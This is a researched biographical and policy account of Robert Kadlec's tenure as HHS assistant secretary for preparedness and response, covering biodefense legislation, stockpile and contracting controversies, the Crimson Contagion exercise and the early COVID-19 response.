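# Robert Kadlec as HHS Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, 2017–2021

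## The office, the laws behind it and Kadlec's career before 2017

Robert Kadlec is an American physician and retired Air Force colonel who served as assistant secretary for preparedness and response at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from August 2017 to January 2021. The assistant secretary is the health secretary's principal adviser on public health emergencies and runs ASPR, the office that prepares for them and coordinates the federal medical response. When COVID-19 reached the United States, Kadlec was in charge of ASPR and had worked on biological weapons for about three decades. As a Senate aide, he had also helped write the law that created his post. His record is therefore a fairly direct way to examine how well American biodefense specialists foresaw a biological disaster and how much one of them could do about it from inside the government.

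### What the office does

ASPR is small by federal standards. Before the pandemic it had about 800 staff and a yearly budget of roughly $3 billion, according to Kadlec's answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Robert P. Kadlec* in 2025, when he was a nominee for a Pentagon post. The office sends federal medical teams to disasters, helps hospitals prepare for them, and houses the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA). BARDA pays companies to take medical countermeasures through the late, expensive stages of development. These are vaccines, drugs, tests and protective equipment used against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. Many of the finished products go into the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal emergency reserve of medicines, vaccines and medical supplies.

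Several agencies share the work of developing, approving and storing medical products for the stockpile. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for basic research, and BARDA pays for late development. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether doctors may use a product. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) ran the warehouses for most of the stockpile's history, but the assistant secretary managed them by the time of the pandemic.

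Command in a disaster is also divided. Under the Stafford Act, a presidential declaration releases federal disaster money and lets the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, assign tasks to other departments. HHS leads the medical and public health response, and ASPR does most of the coordination on the health secretary's behalf.

### Iraq and the argument of the 1990s

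Kadlec began his career as a flight surgeon with an Air Force special operations wing, where his commander put him in charge of medical readiness for chemical, biological and nuclear attack. In August 1990 he reported to a new unit the day before Iraq invaded Kuwait. His commanding general sent him to the Pentagon to join an interagency intelligence group that assessed Iraq's unconventional weapons and helped to plan against them. In *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*, Kadlec (2013) quoted the Defense Department's finding that it had entered the Gulf War with limited stocks of drugs and vaccines, that industry could not fill the gap, and that legal and medical problems had slowed delivery. He served in Iraq as a United Nations weapons inspector in 1994, 1996 and 1998.

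He set out his conclusions from this in two chapters of *Battlefield of the Future*, a book first printed in 1995 by the Air University, the Air Force's center for officer education. The editors, Schneider and Grinter (1998), summarized his argument that biological weapons are inexpensive, easy to produce, hard to detect and hard to defend against, and that an attacker can pass off their effects as natural events.

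Kadlec's argument about cost relied on the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research agency of Congress, which judged biological weapons much simpler and cheaper to develop than nuclear ones and estimated that $10 million would buy a large arsenal. He also pointed out that weapons programs are hard to detect because the equipment has ordinary commercial uses, so a program can be hidden inside a legitimate pharmaceutical plant. His main example was Iraq, where United Nations inspectors could arrive at short notice, take samples and question staff, but still found no conclusive proof of a program that Iraq later admitted to having had. An attacker could deny responsibility because outbreaks also occur naturally. The victim might be unable to tell who was responsible, which would make a threat to retaliate largely ineffective.

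The second chapter extended the point to economics. According to Schneider and Grinter, Kadlec argued that a state could damage a competitor's crops or livestock and plausibly blame nature, since farms already suffer from pests and disease. Some natural infestations had each cost American agriculture $500 million to $900 million. A deliberate attack would aim to cause commercial loss and political instability, without needing a battlefield or human deaths.

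The policy advice in the first chapter anticipates much of his later career. Kadlec thought it was impossible to fully verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, and he expected diplomacy to delay determined states at best. He wanted more human intelligence, a rehearsed federal response, and stockpiles of medicines that officials could hand out within hours. To show the scale of the task, he described the case of a traveler who brought smallpox to New York in 1947. Twelve more cases followed, and the city vaccinated 6.35 million people in under a month. The federal plan of the 1990s made HHS alone responsible for the health consequences of such an event, which Kadlec wrote was more than it could handle. He proposed a government vaccine plant because demand for these vaccines was "virtually zero" unless there was an attack and drug companies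 feared lawsuits.

The main scholarly challenge to the threat argument concerns its claim that biological weapons are easy to make. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) examined past programs, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that gathering the necessary information and expertise did not guarantee a usable weapon. Success also depended on intangible factors that most policy analysis had ignored. In her later book of the same main title, she writes that weapons development is slow and expensive and rarely produces what its sponsors expect, however much they invest. According to her university's summary of the work (George Mason University, 2024), much of the difficulty lies in how scientists share practices and learn from one another, and even a thorough knowledge of civilian biology does not transfer easily to weapons.

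The two accounts differ most clearly on the value of recruiting experienced people. Kadlec warned that one or two veterans of the Soviet program could give a newcomer a breakthrough. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, a couple of recruits would help much less than Kadlec supposed.

In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, Adalja (2015), a physician who had often lectured on the standard view, recalled that a national commission predicted in 2008 that an attack, most likely a biological one, would occur by 2013. No mass-casualty biological attack occurred in that time. This fits her account better than Kadlec's, but it is only weak evidence because a small risk can go unrealized for decades. Kadlec's cost estimate seems the most vulnerable part of his case because it covers the materials and the plant but largely leaves out the odds that the weapon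 will work, though he did concede that delivery was technically difficult and its effects hard to predict. His points about detection and deniability hold up better. Iraq supports his point about detection, and the difficulty of making a weapon has little bearing on whether a victim could tell an attack from a natural outbreak.

### The White House, the Senate and two laws

After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, Kadlec moved to the Homeland Security Council, the White House body that coordinated domestic security policy. He worked there from early 2002 to early 2005 and returned from December 2007 to January 2009 as President George W. Bush's special assistant for biodefense. During the first period he ran an assessment of biodefense that the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Biography* calls end-to-end. He also went to Iraq four times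 in that period to help search for weapons, particularly the smallpox virus.

The assessment led to the White House's *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004), a presidential directive that Kadlec co-wrote. It opens with Bush's warning about small groups "armed with a single vial of a biological agent", a view of the threat close to that in the Air University chapters. Kadlec's 2025 answers call the directive HSPD-33, but it was issued as Homeland Security Presidential Directive 10 and National Security Presidential Directive 33, as the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Biodefense for the 21st Century* page confirms. Government Executive's *Directive defines agency roles in battling bioterrorism* (2004) reported that Bush used it to assign responsibilities among agencies and ordered no major new programs. Congress had to provide any new money and legal powers.

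In April 2005 Kadlec became staff director of a Senate subcommittee on bioterrorism and public health under Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican. He says he helped pass the first of two laws from this period, the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act, or PREP Act, which Bush signed on December 30, 2005. The act addresses the fear of lawsuits that Kadlec had described a decade earlier. Once the health secretary declares an emergency, or a credible risk of one, and names the countermeasures concerned, people harmed by those products cannot sue the federal government, the manufacturers and distributors, the officials who plan the program, or the staff who prescribe and administer the products (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The one exception is willful misconduct, for which victims must bring a special federal claim instead of suing under state law.

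Congress limited patients' ability to sue over injuries because it judged that companies and clinics would otherwise hesitate to make or give the products quickly. The Congressional Research Service (2007) called the limit more severe than those in most federal laws restricting injury suits, and noted that the compensation fund Congress offered in exchange would pay out only if Congress put money into it. The first declaration, in January 2007, covered a vaccine against H5N1 avian influenza. Later ones covered products for other influenza strains, anthrax, botulism, smallpox and radiation sickness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation*.

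The second law, the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, created the job that Kadlec later held. Burr introduced it in July 2006, and Bush signed it on December 19. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)*, the law was shaped by the spread of avian flu across Asia and Europe and by the failures after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, when FEMA sent out federal medical teams without anyone at HHS knowing.

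| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency post at HHS | An assistant secretary with a coordinating role and no Senate confirmation | A Senate-confirmed assistant secretary with power to deploy medical teams and oversight of countermeasure development |
| Federal medical disaster teams | Under Homeland Security | Under HHS from January 2007 |
| Late-stage product development | No dedicated agency | BARDA |
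| Contracts for new countermeasures | Payment on delivery | Payments at milestones too, which companies keep even if the product fails |
| Strategic National Stockpile | CDC administers it | CDC keeps that role, the assistant secretary coordinates, and HHS reviews the contents every year, including supplies other than drugs |

The new post carried less authority than its title suggests. Congress put the health secretary in charge of the federal medical response and made the assistant secretary's first duty to advise. The homeland security secretary still led the overall response to disasters, and both secretaries could order the release of the stockpile. Two months earlier, Congress had also given Homeland Security's chief medical officer primary responsibility for that department's medical issues. The Congressional Research Service expected lawmakers to want to see how the two departments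 would manage the overlap.

According to his CV, which the U.S. Congress published, and his 2025 answers, Kadlec drafted the act. At his confirmation hearing, Kadlec (2017), in *Opening Statement*, said more modestly that he had assisted in drafting the original description of the post under Burr and the Democratic senator Ted Kennedy. Both accounts are probably fair. He was Burr's lead aide on the subject, but the section on countermeasures was added to the bill only in December 2006 and drew on proposals from several senators and a House member. It is unclear whether he was still full-time staff at the end, because the CV lists a consulting job from August 2006 alongside Senate service until August 2007. His 2025 answers and his 2013 paper both misnumber the act as Public Law 109-217. The official record of the U.S. Congress' *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2006) gives 109-417,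 as does the CV.

### BioShield and the guaranteed market

In 2013, when he was a private consultant, Kadlec gave his fullest account of why the government must act as a buyer. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published his paper on Project BioShield. Congress had set up the program in 2004 with $5.593 billion to spend over ten years. The money was about to run out, and Kadlec argued for renewal.

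His argument starts with the economics of drug development. A new product may take more than ten years and over $1 billion to develop. At the fifty largest companies, a candidate that enters human trials has about a one-in-six chance of passing all three phases and being licensed. Ignoring interest and any savings from stopping early, a firm facing those odds must expect a successful drug to return about six times its development cost to break even. An ordinary medicine can offer that return, but a treatment for a disease that almost nobody has, and that one government might someday want, cannot. The company does not know how much the government will buy, whether Congress will keep paying, or who will be liable for side effects.

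BioShield addressed the first two of these worries. Homeland Security first identifies an agent as a material threat, and HHS then decides whether a countermeasure is needed. With White House approval, HHS can sign a contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price up to eight years before it expects the product to be licensed. Originally, HHS paid the company on delivery. This removed the risk that no one would buy a successful product, but, as Kadlec stressed, the company still bore all the risk that the product would fail.

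In the first BioShield contract, in 2004, HHS promised VaxGen, a small California company that had never licensed a vaccine, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed its milestones, and HHS cancelled the contract in December 2006. The contract's design had limited the government's spending to $1.5 million, but the country had no new vaccine. Small firms like VaxGen often ran out of money in the last stages of testing, which the industry calls the "valley of death". Congress created BARDA that December to pay for those stages directly. Kadlec was in effect defending a program in which BARDA shares the cost of development and BioShield promises to buy the resulting products.

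By his count, BioShield had bought eight products for $2.686 billion by the end of 2012, five of them with FDA licenses, and BARDA and its predecessor had supported 80 more candidates. He concluded that the program had achieved its strategic objectives. That conclusion is generous, since the eight products covered four of the fifteen threats that Homeland Security had identified, and Kadlec acknowledged that few large drug companies had joined. The paper discloses that the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group for companies in this business, funded his research. These are reasons to discount his verdict on the results, but they don't undermine the basic point about markets, which the VaxGen case and the Gulf War shortages both support.

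Whether the $5.6 billion was worth spending depends partly on how hard these weapons are to make, which is disputed. Kadlec called BioShield an insurance policy and quoted an Obama administration estimate that one successful attack could cost more than $1 trillion. If the products could prevent all of that loss, the spending would pay for itself at a probability of attack of about 0.6 percent over the decade. If they prevented a tenth of it, the probability would have to be nearly 6 percent. Someone who accepts Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument could easily believe that the probability is 0.6 percent but doubt that it is as high as 6 percent. The case for spending is stronger where the same money also helps against natural disease. Kadlec listed several such benefits, including a portable ventilator, faster diagnostic tests and vaccine factories built for influenza.

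Congress renewed the program in 2013 and authorized up to $2.8 billion through 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. But authorization only permits spending, and lawmakers now had to appropriate the money each year. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Budgeting for Medical Countermeasures* later reported that BioShield had supported the purchase of 27 products in 13 years, and that the switch to annual funding had raised doubts about whether the program could last. By Kadlec's reasoning, the switch was a serious loss because it meant the market was no longer guaranteed.

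### The road to confirmation

In the 1990s Kadlec did not expect genetic engineering to produce new weapons agents soon, but he later told a House committee it was conceivable that someone could design and make an entirely new pathogen "in the not too distant future" (Kadlec, 2014). From January 2015 he was deputy staff director of the Senate Intelligence Committee, where he supervised 35 people who oversaw the country's intelligence agencies.

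That work influenced what he told senators at his confirmation hearing on August 1, 2017. Kadlec said the country faced more diverse and more lethal threats than after September 11, citing the Islamic State, North Korean nuclear missiles, chemical attacks in Syria and cyber warfare. These examples all involve a human enemy, but he also mentioned natural disease elsewhere in the statement. He named the danger of an influenza pandemic among the reasons for the 2006 law, and he wanted a stockpile that could serve in outbreaks and pandemics as well as attacks. He also promised stronger leadership, better detection of disease, a "national contingency health care" system to prepare hospitals for extraordinary events, and work with Congress to renew the 2006 act. He took office later that month.

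## Stockpile decisions and the Crimson Contagion exercise, 2017–2019

Hurricane Harvey struck Texas a week after Kadlec took office, and Irma and Maria soon followed, so he spent his first months largely on sending medical teams to storm zones. In January 2018 he returned to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which had vetted him, to discuss renewing the 2006 act. His priorities in the committee's *Facing 21st Century Public Health Threats* (2019) were much the same as at his confirmation hearing, but the "contingency" health care system had become a "national disaster healthcare system", a regional network that would build on existing hospital coalitions and trauma centers.

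He again began with terrorists and hostile states, but his most specific warning was about influenza. HHS was watching H7N9, a bird flu strain circulating in China, and he saw "ominous trends" in it. American factories could by then make enough bulk vaccine for everyone in the country within six months. But Kadlec said publicly, two years before COVID-19, that HHS had used up the emergency money Congress provided after the H5N1 scare of the mid-2000s, and that the capacity it had paid for needed upkeep. That June, BARDA's director, Rick Bright, told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee that his agency also lacked a specific authority for pandemic influenza funding.

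### The stockpile moves to ASPR

Congress moved the stockpile from the CDC to Homeland Security in 2002 and back in 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2023), and in 2013 Congress gave the assistant secretary authority to coordinate it. ASPR also began operating it on October 1, 2018.

The change affected purchasing most. Previously, ASPR oversaw companies' product development contracts, and the CDC bought and replenished the finished goods. From October, ASPR would both choose and buy the products, according to NDTV's *Inside a Strategic National Stockpile warehouse are supplies*. InsuranceNewsNet reported that Mick Mulvaney, the White House budget director, argued that this would "streamline operational decisions" in emergencies, and that Kadlec called the move "just a natural one".

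Many in public health disagreed. The CDC had spent roughly two decades working with the local agencies that would have to hand out the supplies, and critics thought a transfer would disrupt those relationships. A House bill included the transfer, but the Senate committee's version left it out, according to the Washington Examiner's *CDC would lose control of emergency drug stockpile under House bill*. HHS went ahead before Congress had passed either. Anne Schuchat of the CDC told the House subcommittee that change is "by necessity, disruptive" and that her job was to limit the harm. Bright promised the stockpile would stay in Atlanta, with perhaps one or two people in Washington.

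The CDC's management of the stockpile had also drawn criticism. HHS's inspector general warned in a June 2017 report, included in the documents for that hearing (U.S. House of Representatives, 2018), that the stockpile's readiness could be at risk in an emergency. There was also a reasonable case for letting the office that pays to develop a drug decide whether to buy it. The political drawback, which outside experts raised at the time, was that a single presidential appointee now supervised both decisions and the CDC no longer served as a separate buyer.

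In September 2018 the White House released a National Biodefense Strategy. Kadlec (2019) presented it to Senate appropriators alongside his office's work on national strategies and policies. Bush's 2004 directive had concentrated on weapons, while the new strategy covered natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. It also made the health secretary chair of a cabinet-level steering committee, but it came with no new money and gave HHS no control over other departments' spending.

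### Emergent BioSolutions

Emergent BioSolutions, a Maryland company that makes anthrax and smallpox vaccines, had employed Kadlec as a consultant between his government jobs. House Democrats published the February 2012 agreement alongside the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Preliminary Findings from Investigation into Emergent BioSolutions, Inc* (2021). Emergent agreed to pay his firm $120,000 a year for three years. In return, he would advise on international biodefense and approach senior officials in Saudi Arabia and other countries. In 2012, Kadlec and Emergent's founder, Fuad El-Hibri, also started a biodefense company, East West Protection. Kadlec sold his share to El-Hibri in January 2015.

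He listed neither connection on his 2017 Senate or ethics forms, according to a letter from six Democratic senators (Office of Senator Tammy Baldwin, 2020). Talking Points Memo reported that he answered "none" to a Senate questionnaire item on potentially conflicting business relationships in the past five years. Both connections fell within that period. The committee had little time to notice the omissions. It received his paperwork on July 25, held the hearing on August 1 and planned to take up the nomination the next day, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Nomination Hearing* (2019). HHS later promised to update his disclosure with "publicly-available information previously reported to the Senate", as quoted in Roll Call's *Trump health official’s approach to contracts faces scrutiny* (2020). That wording suggests the Senate already had some of the facts, but it doesn't explain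 why he answered "none".

Four days after Kadlec's nomination, Emergent acquired the rights to a smallpox vaccine from the government's existing supplier. In September 2019, Emergent announced a ten-year HHS contract to supply the vaccine to the stockpile. Roll Call, citing the Washington Post, valued the contract at $2.8 billion and reported that the price per dose was more than twice what the previous supplier had charged. The House Democrats valued the contract at $2 billion. BARDA had also exercised a $261 million option for Emergent's anthrax vaccine that July.

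As a Trump appointee, Kadlec had pledged to stay out of contracts with former clients for two years, and Roll Call noted that the pledge expired in 2019. He had taken office in August 2017, so it ended weeks before Emergent announced the smallpox contract. The pledge may not have covered Emergent, because the executive order behind it counted only clients from the two years before an appointment. The Intercept (2020) reported that Kadlec had also consulted for Bavarian Nordic, which makes a competing smallpox vaccine.

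The senators also wrote that Emergent had reportedly made the stockpile's transfer to ASPR part of its corporate strategy for 2017. This shows the company expected to benefit, but the White House wanted the transfer too, and the letter contains no evidence that Kadlec pursued it on Emergent's behalf.

In May 2020 Bright, whom HHS had moved out of BARDA, filed a whistleblower complaint. He alleged that Kadlec and other officials steered contracts toward friends and former business associates. He also described ASPR Next, a program Kadlec set up in 2019 for unconventional ideas, as a slush fund. The complaint did not mention Kadlec's connection to Emergent. HHS replied that federal contracting officers had handled the contracts, that Bright's lawyers had not identified one that broke procurement rules, and that ASPR Next had not paid for any drug or vaccine development. According to Roll Call,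 HHS added that Kadlec weighed the advice of career experts and scientists and then applied his own expertise.

The COVID-19 award did the most damage to Kadlec's reputation. On May 24, 2020, HHS gave Emergent a $628 million contract, most of it to reserve manufacturing space. The main site was the company's Bayview plant in Baltimore, one of three that BARDA had set up with industry for emergencies. The government paid about $27 million a month whether or not the plant made anything. On April 1, BARDA reviewers had found "substantial evidence" that Bayview did not meet manufacturing standards, according to *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. FDA inspectors also found untrained staff and weak barriers against contamination that April. In August, Kadlec asked for a "priority rating" for the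 contract, and his office judged that Emergent had the experience and capacity for the work.

In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson discovered that material from AstraZeneca's vaccine, which Emergent made in the same plant, had probably contaminated a batch of its own vaccine. Early reports put the loss at up to 15 million doses. The House inquiry, which began that April, found a much larger loss. Its staff report of May 2022 put the figure at nearly 400 million doses, and in August the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis raised that by 135 million, to 525 million. Emergent had received $330 million by the time the Biden administration ended the contract in November 2021.

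Kadlec has said he signed off on the contract but did not negotiate it, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported, and he later acknowledged that the decision was risky. He is not responsible for the whole loss, because about 225 million of the 525 million doses were produced after July 2021, when he had left office and the Biden administration had allowed the plant to restart. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca also audited Bayview in June 2020, found serious faults and still signed contracts worth a combined $656 million. They did so partly on the administration's recommendation, but their decisions suggest that a shortage of vaccine plants explains the choice of Bayview at least as well as favoritism does. ASPR's decision to vouch for the plant months after its own reviewers had found it deficient is harder to defend.

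When President Trump nominated Kadlec for a Pentagon post in 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office again raised both the disclosure charge and the criticism of the contracts in *Warren Presses Trump Pentagon Nominee to Explain Record* (2025).

### Did bioterrorism crowd out pandemic supplies?

A broader criticism is that Kadlec prepared for the wrong disaster. A former official told the Washington Post that under Kadlec the office turned toward "intentional attacks, terrorist attacks, and definitely away from natural disease outbreaks", a remark quoted in The Week's *Trump official in charge of national stockpile bet big on smallpox*. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer advocacy group, made the same criticism in *Preparing for the wrong war*.

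The spending figures give it some support. The stockpile's budget was roughly half a billion dollars a year. Buntz (2021) wrote in *Amid controversy, Biden cancels Emergent Biosolutions visit*, citing a New York Times investigation, that almost half of the budget over the previous ten years had gone to Emergent's anthrax vaccine. Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation* gave the share as more than half. By either figure, the vaccine used about $250 million a year, which left little for masks and ventilators.

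But most of that decade came before Kadlec took office. He was a private consultant or a Senate aide until 2017, and the CDC bought the stockpile's supplies until October 2018. Congress had also designed the system mainly for deliberate attacks. Project BioShield pays only for products against threats that Homeland Security has identified, while money for pandemic influenza came mostly in emergency bills after a scare. By January 2018, the stockpile held 14 BioShield products, and Kadlec told senators that the growing number of eligible products made it harder to buy and maintain enough of each. His own argument for a guaranteed market was also a reason to keep buying them, since a sole buyer that stops buying may lose the factory that makes the product.

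The smallpox contract weakens this defense, because the government signed it during his tenure. It averages $200 million to $280 million a year, depending on whose total is right, equal to 40 to 56 percent of the stockpile's annual budget. Talking Points Memo also reported that he pressed for a larger supply of the vaccine. He seems to have inherited the imbalance and then committed the government to another decade of it, after warning the Senate that pandemic money had run out. Later officials have kept buying smallpox products. In March 2026, HHS gave Emergent a contract of about $54 million for another one, according to *Emergent BioSolutions Gets $60m in Smallpox Contracts* (Baker, 2026).

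### Crimson Contagion

Crimson Contagion, an exercise Kadlec's office ran in 2019, is the best evidence that the office took natural outbreaks seriously. After the 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks, ASPR wanted to rehearse an emergency in which an agency other than FEMA would lead the federal response. It held a discussion exercise inside HHS in January, another with Chicago and Illinois in April, and a seminar for federal agencies and states in May. From August 13 to 16, it ran a functional exercise, in which agencies activated their operations centers and made decisions without deploying people or equipment.

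Kadlec was the exercise director. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), 12 states took part, along with 87 hospitals, more than 100 private partners, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, and 15 tribal nations and pueblos. The federal side consisted of 19 departments and agencies and the White House National Security Council. More than 35 operations centers opened. The first day covered coordination and public messages, the second information sharing, the third financing, and the fourth keeping government running.

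In the scenario, tourists in China fall ill with a new strain of H7N9, leave through Lhasa airport and carry it home. Doctors detect the first American case in Chicago. Flu drugs such as Tamiflu work against the strain, but the H7N9 vaccine in the stockpile does not match it and can serve only as a first, priming dose. The exercise starts 47 days after the first American case, when the health secretary has already declared an emergency. Forecasts in the scenario give a 90 percent chance of very high severity, with 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead, or about 0.5 percent of those who fall ill. The 1918 pandemic killed about 675,000 Americans in a much smaller population.

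Federal plans named HHS as the lead, but the exercise showed that it had no way to assign tasks to other departments and little money to pay them. HHS's evaluators reviewed the available laws and found a gap in each.

| Law or directive | What it offered | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Policy Directive 44 (2016) | A department other than Homeland Security can lead | No power to assign tasks to other departments or fund them |
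| Public Health Service Act | HHS leads the medical response | Very limited authority over other departments |
| Economy Act | HHS can request services from other agencies | HHS must reimburse them and had no funds ready |
| Stafford Act | FEMA can assign tasks and use disaster money | The definition of "major disaster" does not mention a pandemic |
| Defense Production Act | Government can speed up critical supplies | Participants were unsure how to use it |

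A 2003 directive still put the homeland security secretary in charge, so participants disagreed about what "lead" meant. Some thought HHS led everything, while others thought it led only on health and left the wider consequences to FEMA. In practice they followed the second reading, and both agencies then sent the White House their own briefings for senior leaders. States could not tell whether ASPR or the CDC was responsible for what. This resulted partly from the divided command in the 2006 act that Kadlec had helped to write.

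HHS concluded that FEMA's disaster fund was probably unavailable. The president could declare an "emergency", a looser category than a major disaster, but he would probably do so state by state, and the fund was unlikely to cover vaccine purchases anyway. The only precedent the evaluators found was for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey in 2000. HHS would need more than $10 billion as soon as a pandemic strain appeared, including $6.2 billion to make vaccine, but emergency money from Congress could take two months or more to arrive. $10 billion was about twenty years of the stockpile's entire budget. Moving the anthrax money to masks would have helped hospitals but could not have closed that gap.

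The country also lacked the factories or raw materials for almost every product it would need, including vaccines, drugs, N95 masks, needles and syringes. Imports would not fill the gap because every other country would want the same goods. Kadlec had been more optimistic in January 2018, when he told senators that the country could make enough bulk vaccine for everyone. Using that vaccine would also require filling vials and supplying syringes.

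The exercise also exposed smaller failures. HHS verbally permitted Illinois and Chicago to redirect federal grants but never put the permission in writing, so local officials could not have spent the money. New England states asked how to ration care in overwhelmed hospitals and had received no answer when the exercise ended. Chicago's health department was more positive. *Public Health Preparedness Successes* (Shields and Shipman-Amuwo, 2019) includes the deployment of protective equipment and a request to the stockpile among the department's successes, but also lists problems with communication and technology.

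These findings forecast the federal government's weak points in a pandemic very well. But the exercise started on day 47, with the virus already identified, so nobody practiced the first weeks, when officials have to build up testing and decide how seriously to take uncertain reports.

Kadlec signed the report's cover message on December 9, 2019, three weeks before officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. He asked readers for "workable solutions" that they could write into policies and plans, and predicted that the commitment he had seen would save lives in a severe pandemic.

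Very little had changed by January 2020, when the first American COVID-19 case appeared. President Trump had signed an executive order on modernizing influenza vaccines in September 2019, but its first task was to estimate what more domestic manufacturing would cost, and HHS still listed that estimate as a recommendation in its final report on the exercise, dated January 2020. States said they would use the lessons to revise their own plans. The main federal proposals were a $10 billion contingency fund and clear legal power for HHS to lead, direct and pay for a response. Both needed action by Congress or the White House, and neither was in place when the first case appeared.

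## The COVID-19 response and Operation Warp Speed, 2020–2021

When the first American case appeared in January 2020, Kadlec controlled the stockpile, BARDA and the federal medical teams, and coordinated the medical side of the federal response. He did not control the CDC, which tracked the disease and made the first test, or the FDA, which decided whether other laboratories could use their own tests. He also lacked the emergency fund that Crimson Contagion had shown HHS would need.

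### The handover to FEMA

At the end of January, President Trump set up a task force under Alex Azar, the health secretary. Kadlec was a member, though not a prominent one. At the February 7 briefing, Azar introduced five other officials who would speak and then mentioned that Kadlec had joined them (Rev, 2020). Vice President Mike Pence took over the task force on February 26. In mid-March FEMA, an agency of another department, took over coordination of the whole federal response, leaving ASPR to run the medical part.

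In his 2025 answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Kadlec said he led the medical response with a staff of 1,200 and a budget of about $250 billion. That budget was roughly eighty times ASPR's budget before the pandemic. The White House, FEMA and later the Defense Department shared control of the work it paid for, so its size is a poor measure of his authority.

HHS's evaluators of the exercise had been too pessimistic about the Stafford Act, expecting any emergency declarations to come state by state. On March 13 Trump declared one emergency for the whole country, and a week later he declared a major disaster in New York. By mid-April he had declared one in every state, relying on a broad reading of the law, whose definition of a major disaster did not mention pandemics.

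The funding forecast was closer. The forecast was for a need of more than $10 billion and a wait of two months or more, and Congress provided about $8.3 billion on March 6, a little over six weeks after the first confirmed case. The exercise began 47 days into the outbreak in the United States, so participants had not rehearsed the weeks before that point. In the real pandemic, day 47 fell around March 8, when the virus was spreading in several states.

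### The evacuations

ASPR spent much of those weeks bringing Americans home. Between January 28 and February 17, the State Department flew 808 people from the Wuhan area and 329 from the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship under quarantine at Yokohama, Japan. HHS held them for 14 days at five military bases.

The Government Accountability Office found in *HHS Should Clarify Agency Roles for Emergency Return of U.S. Citizens* (2021) that HHS agencies disagreed about who was in charge of the return. According to the report, ASPR took control on January 29, the day the first flight landed at March Air Reserve Base in California, but its management team did not deploy there until January 31. ASPR's staff on the base thought they were supporting the CDC and the HHS agency for family services. The CDC took two days to issue a quarantine order, and one passenger tried to leave in the meantime. The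 Crimson Contagion exercise had not included bringing citizens home during an outbreak, so the agencies were working out their roles as the planes arrived.

Kadlec's defenders argued that the evacuations were necessary to protect Americans, while critics thought they distracted his office from preparing hospitals at home. On February 25, Azar counted 57 known cases in the country, 43 of them among evacuees, according to Rev (2020). The count missed most infections inside the country because the CDC's first test kits had failed and laboratories were testing very few people. This made the evacuations look like the center of the problem.

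The most disputed decision concerned the *Diamond Princess*. The State Department had promised that no infected person would fly. But after more than 300 passengers had left the ship and boarded buses for the airport, officials learned that 14 of them had tested positive.

Anne Schuchat of the CDC argued on a conference call that the government should keep this promise and that the 14 could infect others, according to a Washington Post account in the Press Herald. Kadlec replied that the two planes were ready for passengers who fell ill on the way. Each had 18 seats behind ten-foot plastic sheeting, and infectious disease doctors would be on board. Another official said the alternative might have been "pulling grandma out in the pouring rain". William Walters, a State Department medical official, later defended using the isolation area as "just the right thing", according to WISH-TV's *CDC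 confirms 34 case of novel coronavirus in US*.

Accounts differ on who approved the flight. GAO found that ASPR's leaders approved it against CDC guidance, and that ASPR's own field staff had warned it would be "unsafe and dangerous". The Post reported that the State Department made the final decision. State officials told GAO that the CDC's leaders had also agreed, but this is hard to believe because Schuchat wrote at the time that the CDC had "explicitly recommended against it" and asked officials to leave the agency out of the announcement.

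Doctors eventually diagnosed COVID-19 in 43 of the 329 evacuees. That count doesn't show whether anyone caught it on the planes, since the passengers had come from a ship where 712 of 3,711 people tested positive. *Public Health Responses to COVID-19 Outbreaks on Cruise Ships*, a CDC report, also shows that 46.5 percent of those 712 had no symptoms when tested. HHS had cleared the evacuees partly because they had no symptoms, so other infected people were probably on board besides the 14. Removing the 14 would have reduced the risk but not eliminated it. That helps Kadlec's medical argument somewhat but doesn't excuse the broken promise. One passenger, a retired nurse, said she learned about the infections only after landing in California.

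### Masks and other supplies

Kadlec had signed a report in December 2019 that predicted a shortage of N95 masks. In early March 2020, HHS estimated that the country would need 3.5 billion masks in a year of severe pandemic and that the stockpile held about 1 percent of that. On March 4, HHS announced that it would buy 500 million N95s over 18 months, about a tenth of the estimated need for that period. In April it ordered 30,000 ventilators from General Motors and 43,000 from Philips. Other governments were looking for the same supplies. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of U.S. Domestic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* reported almost 90,000 confirmed cases in 58 countries by early March.

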